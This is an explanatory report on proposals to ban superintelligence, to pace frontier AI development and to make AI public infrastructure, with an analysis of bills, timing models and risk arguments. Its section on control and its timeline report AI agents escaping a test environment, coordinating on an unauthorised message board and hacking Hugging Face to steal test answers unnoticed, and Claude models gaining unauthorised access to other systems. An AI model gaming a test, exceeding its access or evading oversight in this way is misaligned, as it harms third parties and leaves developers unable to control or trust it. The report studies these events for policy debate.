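# Proposals to ban AI development and to treat AI as public infrastructure

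## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Governments, campaigners and AI companies disagree about whether anyone should keep building more capable artificial intelligence, and about who should own and control it. Some legislators and researchers want laws banning the most advanced systems. Others want governments to build AI themselves, as they build roads and run libraries, or to own part of the companies that build it. Several heads of leading AI companies want to slow development but not stop it. US President Donald Trump's administration prefers to let the companies police themselves.

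Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although bills and draft treaties define it in different ways. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A White House document that uses the new term may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

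### How companies make a frontier model

AI development starts with specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres, which can each use as much electricity as a sizeable town. Developers also gather huge quantities of text, computer code and images, much of it from the internet.

The developer then trains the model, which is a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights). Training automatically adjusts these numbers again and again until the model predicts the data well. Later rounds reward the model for solving problems and for answering as its developer wants. A large training run can occupy a data centre for months. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and call the computing power it uses "compute".

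After training, the developer runs copies of the model for users, again in data centres. Some developers publish the weights instead, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model once people have copied it.

Few organisations can afford all this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies that signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, and they reasonably represent the American side: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train models, and Nvidia, which sells chips. China has its own developers, such as DeepSeek. AI systems now do part of the work too. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the new code in the company's codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Fear of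 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, motivates several of the proposals below.

The proposals act on different parts of AI development. A halt to data-centre construction limits how many chips developers can use, while a pause on frontier training leaves existing models running. A government that builds public AI has to pay for chips, data and training itself, while one that takes shares in AI companies gets a vote on how the companies handle these without paying for them.

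### The positions

The most restrictive position is a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported a similar bill in the United Kingdom. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts as superintelligent any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than outperforming people at nearly everything. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026)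 objected on free-market grounds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to outlaw.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, have drafted an international counterpart. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict the most dangerous research. Current, safe applications would stay available. The restrictions would have no fixed end date and would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

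A moratorium, or pause, is a halt that its backers mean to be temporary. Alongside its ban, the Sanders-Casar bill includes a moratorium that would stop advanced development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on frontier training until developers have proven it safe, according to Longterm Wiki. PauseAI's proposal is hard to tell from a ban because, although a regulator can write rules by a known date, nobody knows when, or whether, anyone will be able to prove a frontier model safe.

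Other moratorium proposals would stop the construction of AI data centres, including one that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, made in March 2026. Their moratorium would last until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions, which Gizmodo set out. Restrictions of this kind have popular support. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that 46 of 47 measures restricting data-centre development passed in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that 70 percent of Americans told Gallup they opposed such construction in their area. These figures are weak evidence of support for a halt to training, because people can oppose a nearby data centre without opposing AI.

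Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, which "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as its most prominent advocate, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, also spoke in July 2026 of a "need to pace it as the models get more capable" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

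More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that month titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* quoted the company as saying in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause". That favours a slowdown, but it is weaker than the call for a pause in the headline. By November, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Wanting the option of a pause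 is consistent with thinking it wrong to use it now, but Amodei's later wording leaves little room for ever using it, unless someone discovers that nobody can build AI safely.

Advocates of public AI object less to the speed of development than to its control by a few private companies. They want governments or other public bodies to provide data centres, training data and models that anyone may use, alongside the commercial ones. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) compared the idea to a postal service that keeps delivering to places that private couriers abandon. The Public AI Network, a loose coalition of researchers and policy specialists, promotes public AI. A European project, OpenEuroLLM, set out to build openly available models for Europe's languages.

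Senator Bernie Sanders would extend public ownership to the private companies themselves. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would move half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The public would then profit from AI it had not built, and its representatives would vote the shares.

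Finally, Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, want the market to drive development under light rules. They rely mainly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, as Mascellino pointed out. In practice, the administration has intervened more than this view implies. Officials privately admitted that a wholly hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

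### Why one person can hold several positions

These positions concern different aspects of AI, so they do not form a single scale from "stop" to "go". A ban concerns what anyone may build, pacing concerns the speed of development, and public AI and public ownership concern who provides the technology and who profits from it. Someone can consistently want superintelligence outlawed and ordinary AI run for the public.

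Sanders is the clearest example of someone who supports both restrictions and public ownership. Within seven months he proposed the data-centre moratorium, the public stake in AI companies and the ban on superintelligence. The plans also overlap. One condition for lifting the moratorium is that the public share in AI's economic gains, and when Sanders introduced the ownership bill he said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". On that view, public shares would give Americans a way to slow AI development as well as a source of income.

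The two bills are consistent with each other, but the ban could shrink the fund. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion, based on company valuations from June 2026. Part of that value may rest on investors' hopes for systems that the ban would outlaw.

Other people also side with more than one camp. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and, three years later, signed the White House accord as head of xAI. Amodei also signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, agrees with Sanders in opposing data centres. But some of the proposals do conflict. Policy on frontier training cannot follow both Amodei's essays and the Sanders-Casar bill, because the bill would halt work that Amodei wants to continue under supervision.

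### Events from the 2023 letter to December 2026

- March 2023: more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- February 2025: public AI becomes a talking point at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- October 2025: scientists and public figures call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it.
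- February 2026: governments at a summit in New Delhi adopt a declaration in favour of inclusive and accessible AI, as Common Dreams recounted.
- March 2026: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce their data-centre moratorium bill.
- 18 June 2026: Sanders introduces the bill for a public stake in AI companies.
- 16 July 2026: more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and other leaders sign the Rome Declaration, which calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI.
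- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.
- 28 July 2026: employees of the leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their plan to ban superintelligence.
- 23 September 2026: they unveil the bill, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence in it, as reported in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).
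- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House accord.
- Early October 2026: Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- November 2026: Amodei outlines legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.
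- 2 December 2026: Sanders tells the Senate that AI is a national emergency and asks again for the pause and the ban.

### Three tests

The proposals have different aims, so this report compares them mainly on equity, safety and feasibility.

Equity depends on who gains from a proposal, who loses and who decides. A proposal can be equitable in one of these respects and not in another. A public stake in AI companies could spread the profits across a whole country and still give nothing to people elsewhere. Delay also harms particular people. Amodei recalled that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

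Safety here means a proposal's effect on the total risk of large-scale harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over AI systems. If one company stops and its rivals race ahead, as Anthropic warned in June 2026, the risk may only shift to those rivals. The same could happen if a country halts alone.

A proposal is feasible if governments can adopt it, pay for it and enforce it. For public AI, the main difficulty is funding. The World Economic Forum compared a reported European investment of $56 million in an open model with an estimated €30–35 billion for the first three years of a shared European research centre. The first obstacle to a ban is getting it adopted. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported that the Sanders-Casar bill had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and that Sanders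 would reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Democrats will then decide which bills come to a vote, but Trump can veto any that pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

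## Why do people want to ban advanced AI?

Most people who want to ban superintelligence do not object to AI as such. They fear that a system far more capable than people could act against everyone's wishes, and that nobody would then be able to stop it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers may soon build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend.
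3. If people lost control of one, they might never regain it, and everyone could die.
4. Competition stops any one developer from holding back.
5. So only a prohibition that binds every developer is safe.

To conclude from the first four claims that advanced AI should be banned, one must also believe that nothing weaker than a ban would work. Someone could accept all four and still think that slower, supervised development would give researchers enough time to learn how to control such systems. Advocates of a ban and advocates of pacing disagree mostly about whether a weaker measure would be enough.

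Many supporters of a ban also argue that a few companies have no right to impose even a modest danger on everyone else without their consent.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The public campaign began in March 2023 with a much smaller request than a ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter asking for a six-month pause, which none of the leading laboratories observed. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. They also objected to leaving decisions about AI development to unelected technology leaders.

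Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers do not write goals into a model. Training strengthens whatever internal processes lead to good scores, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that those processes may produce quite different behavior once the system is more capable and meets situations that its training did not cover. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from correcting it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), describes their remedy as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

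MIRI (2026) expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods", which leaves open that better methods might work. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares even seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second text, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

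More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the Statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon as a signatory. A list that includes both a British prince and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, is better evidence of political support than of danger. The wording probably helped attract signatures too, because it doesn't define when either condition would be met or who would decide. People can sign whether they expect researchers to solve the problem in five years or never.

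Yudkowsky and Soares had already proposed a treaty of unlimited duration when the online magazine Persuasion published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* in June 2026. Its author, Andrea Miotti, founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti (2026) wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement, backed by sanctions and export controls against anyone who tries to develop it. Miotti argues that no technical solution to the dangers of superintelligence is in sight, and that even if one scientist found one, another company or country could still rush ahead without it.

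The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is often mentioned alongside calls for a ban, but it is more moderate, and advocates of pacing can claim it at least as fairly as advocates of a ban can. Its signatories met at an assembly of more than 200 participants, held mostly at the Vatican (CADE, *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*, 2026). In the text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), they ask governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared verification and evaluations, and they ask that nobody start fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. They do not ask for a ban on superintelligence. The one AI treaty they request would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into the control of nuclear weapons. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI,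 Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) puts this demand first.

### Is superintelligence close?

Several leading companies are trying to build superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. But a company's goals are weak evidence of how soon it could reach them, and tests of current models are better evidence.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because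 the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, METR also relied on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It did agree with Anthropic that the models had posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The public can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster.

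Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, is the best-known critic of the claim that superintelligence is near. He has argued that language models lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. If he is right, superintelligence would need designs that nobody yet has. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that rivalled a cat at learning. He has compared early regulation to demanding rules in 1925 for airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe by building and improving them, and by that analogy a ban would prevent them from making advanced AI safe in the same way.

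METR's results make LeCun's argument less reassuring, because a system might automate much of AI research without a cat's understanding of the physical world. They do not refute him, since he has a different kind of ability in mind. The objection that a ban is premature is strong only against laws that restrict current training and research. If superintelligence is decades away, a law against superintelligence alone would do almost no harm in the meantime. But serious proposals usually do restrict current work, because nobody knows exactly at what point AI would become superintelligent.

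### Can developers control what they build?

Advocates of a ban have their best evidence on whether developers understand and control their models. Miotti explains that engineers "grow" AI systems out of data and cannot simply inspect them to learn how they work. He cites Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside a model. People can control something without understanding it, as doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but in 2026 developers lost control of some of their models.

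The most serious known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models tried to get the answers to a test. OpenAI was giving the test to many AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task by themselves. According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated with METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

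OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed the incident to models resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". (A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions.) The company called it the most severe case of its kind that it had found, and said that a research model used only internally had been the main driver. Outsiders can confirm part of this account. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

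Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had any goal beyond succeeding on a test. This is only slightly reassuring, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a machine that pursues a goal by means its developers would forbid, not one that hates people or wants power. Hundreds of agents did this together while nobody at the company noticed.

Anthropic has had this problem too. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. These cases are more ambiguous than OpenAI's because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the mistake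 explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents but missed the fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR's evaluators reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently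 ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted nothing.

Critics of the ban can point out that independent evaluators found the present risk low. Advocates can answer that the main reason is the models' limited capability, which developers are working every day to increase. The advocates seem to be right that if a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, its safety is no evidence that the next model will be safe. This does not mean that alignment research will fail, but nobody has yet shown that it is keeping up with capabilities.

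### Would a failure be permanent?

The step from misbehaving agents to human extinction has the least direct evidence. People discovered the attack on Hugging Face, investigated it and published what they found. A critic could reasonably see this as normal for a dangerous technology, where accidents happen and engineers learn from them.

Advocates reply that people can recover from such accidents only while AI systems remain weaker than the institutions that oversee them. Miotti argues that a superintelligence could overpower a country's security forces and, unlike a nuclear weapon, would not need a human to decide to use it. On this view, surviving any number of small failures cannot show that people would survive a large one. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might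 be the last. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another.

The reply is coherent, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since the only decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Estimates of the probability therefore rest on judgement and differ enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain. Other advocates of a ban say a one-in-ten chance would be intolerable. Sceptics such as LeCun put the probability far lower, because they expect people to design AI systems that stay under control, as they have with other machines. No experiment has yet settled who is right, and a case for a ban that depends on near-certain doom is much harder to defend than one that depends on a risk of only a few percent.

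### Does competition force developers on?

The claim that competition stops any one developer from holding back is too strong. Miotti acknowledges that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei also lists the company's strict biological safeguards among several safety measures that cost it business.

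A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend, namely that a developer may accept the disadvantage of holding back for a while, but not indefinitely while its rivals go on. Anthropic's record supports this. Critics complain that its revised safety policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that a company at the frontier has far more power to raise the industry's standards. Any developer that reasons this way has a reason to keep up with its rivals.

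The weaker claim is a reason for common rules, but those rules could limit the speed of AI development instead of banning it. They would also help only if foreign rivals accepted them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any country that understood the danger would want to join.

### Who agreed to the risk?

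The Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent". This objection applies even if the chance of disaster is low. If a firm planned an experiment with a one percent chance of destroying a city, the residents could object without having to show that the chance was higher.

Polls suggest that many people object to how AI is being developed. A comment under plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, reports that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The question does not mention anything people would have to give up, which makes it fairly easy to favor waiting.

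The argument about consent is a reason not to let private companies decide alone, but it is incomplete as a case for a ban. If a legislature authorised the work after a full debate, many of the complaints about consent would disappear in that country, even though the danger would be the same. People elsewhere would still have had no vote. A ban would also be imposed on people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early superintelligence, so if they considered only their own interests, they should want it sooner.

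Advocates could reply that withholding a possible cure differs from exposing someone to a new danger. Most systems of medical ethics draw that distinction, and patients who badly want an untested drug do not usually have a right to it. Bostrom likens the launch of superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but a patient can refuse surgery, while nobody could opt out of the launch.

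### What would a delay cost?

The surgical comparison points to a drawback of a ban that its advocates rarely consider. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save most of them.

For people now alive, delaying superintelligence by a year would save as many lives as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. This assumes, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and that an unsafe one would kill everybody. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent, so a year's delay would mean about 60 million deaths that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average.

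The exact figure depends on the initial risk. Let p be the risk of extinction if developers launch now, q the risk if they wait, and d the share of people who die during the wait. Launching now and waiting save the same number of people when 1 − p = (1 − d)(1 − q). The table applies this equation to delays of one and ten years, assuming that 0.75 percent of the remaining people die each year.

| Risk if developers launch now | Risk must fall to this in one year | Risk must fall to this in ten years |
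|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | no fall is enough |
| 5% | 4.3% | no fall is enough |
| 10% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 13.7% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 46.1% |

By this calculation, a short delay is easy to justify if researchers use it well, but a long one is harder to justify. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could not use it to defend a ten-year halt, even if ten years of research would remove the risk, because about 7 percent of people now alive would die during the halt.

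The sum's largest omission is everyone not yet born, whom extinction would prevent from living. Anyone who gives them much weight will accept far longer delays for a small gain in safety. The sum also leaves out people's wish that their children and their world should outlast them. Including either would strengthen the case for waiting, as would dropping the assumption that AI would prevent every death at once, since a real superintelligence would surely save fewer. Other omissions favour moving faster once they are counted, namely improvements in quality of life and help against other threats such as engineered pandemics. The sum also leaves out outcomes between paradise and extinction, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power.

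Bostrom's paper contains more elaborate versions of the same trade-off. In the simplest, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, whenever x is below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 percent.

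If safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually a few years at most. Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, since fast progress soon removes the danger and slow progress makes waiting pointless. But if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this view of present methods, so the model does not refute them, and they disagree with Bostrom about the numbers that go into it.

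In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the result is not a complete verdict because other important factors also count. The paper deliberately considers only people who already exist, which critics think leaves out most of what matters. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

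For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before they deploy it. Researchers would learn most during that pause because they could study the real system. The attack on Hugging Face is a serious problem for this plan because it came mainly from a model that OpenAI was testing and had never released. A pause before deployment offers little protection if the system can do damage before anyone deploys it.

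### Could a halt make the danger worse?

All these calculations depend on the assumption that waiting lowers the risk. Bostrom lists several ways it might not, and the best known is an "overhang" of unused computing power. If governments stopped large training runs, manufacturers could still produce more chips and researchers could still improve algorithms. If the available computing power doubled every year, there would be 32 times as much after a five-year halt. Developers could then leap to a far more capable model, skipping the intermediate ones that everybody might have learned from.

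The objection is strong against a pause that covers only training and ends on a fixed date. It is weaker against the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which also covers computing infrastructure and research into algorithms, so much less would accumulate. The Statement's two conditions also weaken the objection, at least in theory, because they set no date on which everyone would be free to race again.

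But this answer requires a much wider ban. Bostrom worries that strong controls could push the world toward totalitarianism, and a government that polices research into algorithms has to monitor what scientists write as well as what companies build. Miotti expects chips and algorithms to improve so much that monitoring may become impossible within a few years. He gives this as a reason to act quickly, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a ban on large training runs would last long unless governments also slowed these improvements.

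## What would the proposed bans prohibit?

Sanders has introduced two federal bills that would restrict AI. His and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, would restrict AI systems themselves. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4214, would restrict the data centers where companies train and run them. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

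| | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors (S. 5493) | Pause on advanced AI (S. 5493) | Data-centre moratorium (S. 4214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Developing or deploying the systems; also possessing or funding any with a precursor trait | Developing the systems | Building or upgrading AI data centres; exporting chips for AI to most countries |
| Definition | Beats people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity, or shows one of six precursor traits | Trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Used for AI "at scale", or above 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling |
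| Who enforces it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same department | Energy Department; Commerce Department for exports |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution for companies | The same | None stated, but the Energy Department could hold up later permits |
| What ends it | Nothing: the ban on superintelligence is permanent | The department is fully staffed and has set rules | Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the moratorium |
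| Status in December 2026 | In a Senate committee | In a Senate committee | In a Senate committee |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The announced definition covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The full text, as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Under either wording, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

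The bill also prohibits systems that might be on the way to superintelligence. Its sponsors call the warning signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and list six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
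- the capacity to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the ability to modify its own functions.

When the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill, it also singled out systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Any one trait would make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and the ban on deployment would cover a company's internal use.

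The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and would cover all systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, whatever they can do. It would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

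"Fully staffed" is an odd condition, because few government departments ever have every post filled. It would also give the president a good deal of control over the length of the pause. A president who wanted a long pause could leave posts empty, while one who disliked the bill could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules.

The sponsors modelled the prison terms on existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would dissolve offending companies, which the September summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason pointed out. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they know of a substantial risk and go ahead anyway, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to build a prohibited system.

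Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Other people who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

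The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. He opposed the bill because its ban is permanent and the United States would adopt it alone. He was responding to the version of 3 September, but the later changes to the definition do not affect either objection.

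Marcus is right that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter than what many campaigners have asked for. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Sanders quotes approvingly in his data-centre bill, would lift the prohibition once there was scientific consensus and public support. The Act has no such provision. The difference is smaller in practice, because Congress can repeal any law and would probably want to repeal this one if researchers ever agreed that superintelligence was safe. But repeal requires a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, so opponents of a safe superintelligence could keep the ban in place more easily than under the Statement's terms.

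### The data-centre moratorium

From the day it became law, the data-centre bill would prohibit anyone from building or upgrading an "artificial intelligence data center", even if work had already started. The bill does not regulate AI models, so companies could go on training them in existing data centres.

A site meets the definition if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase that Sanders leaves undefined. It also meets the definition, whether or not it is used for AI, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. The Energy Department's largest supercomputers, which simulate nuclear weapons and the climate among other things, draw more than 20 megawatts and use liquid cooling. The bill has no exemption for public bodies, so the Secretary of Energy would apparently have to enforce a ban on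 upgrading these supercomputers.

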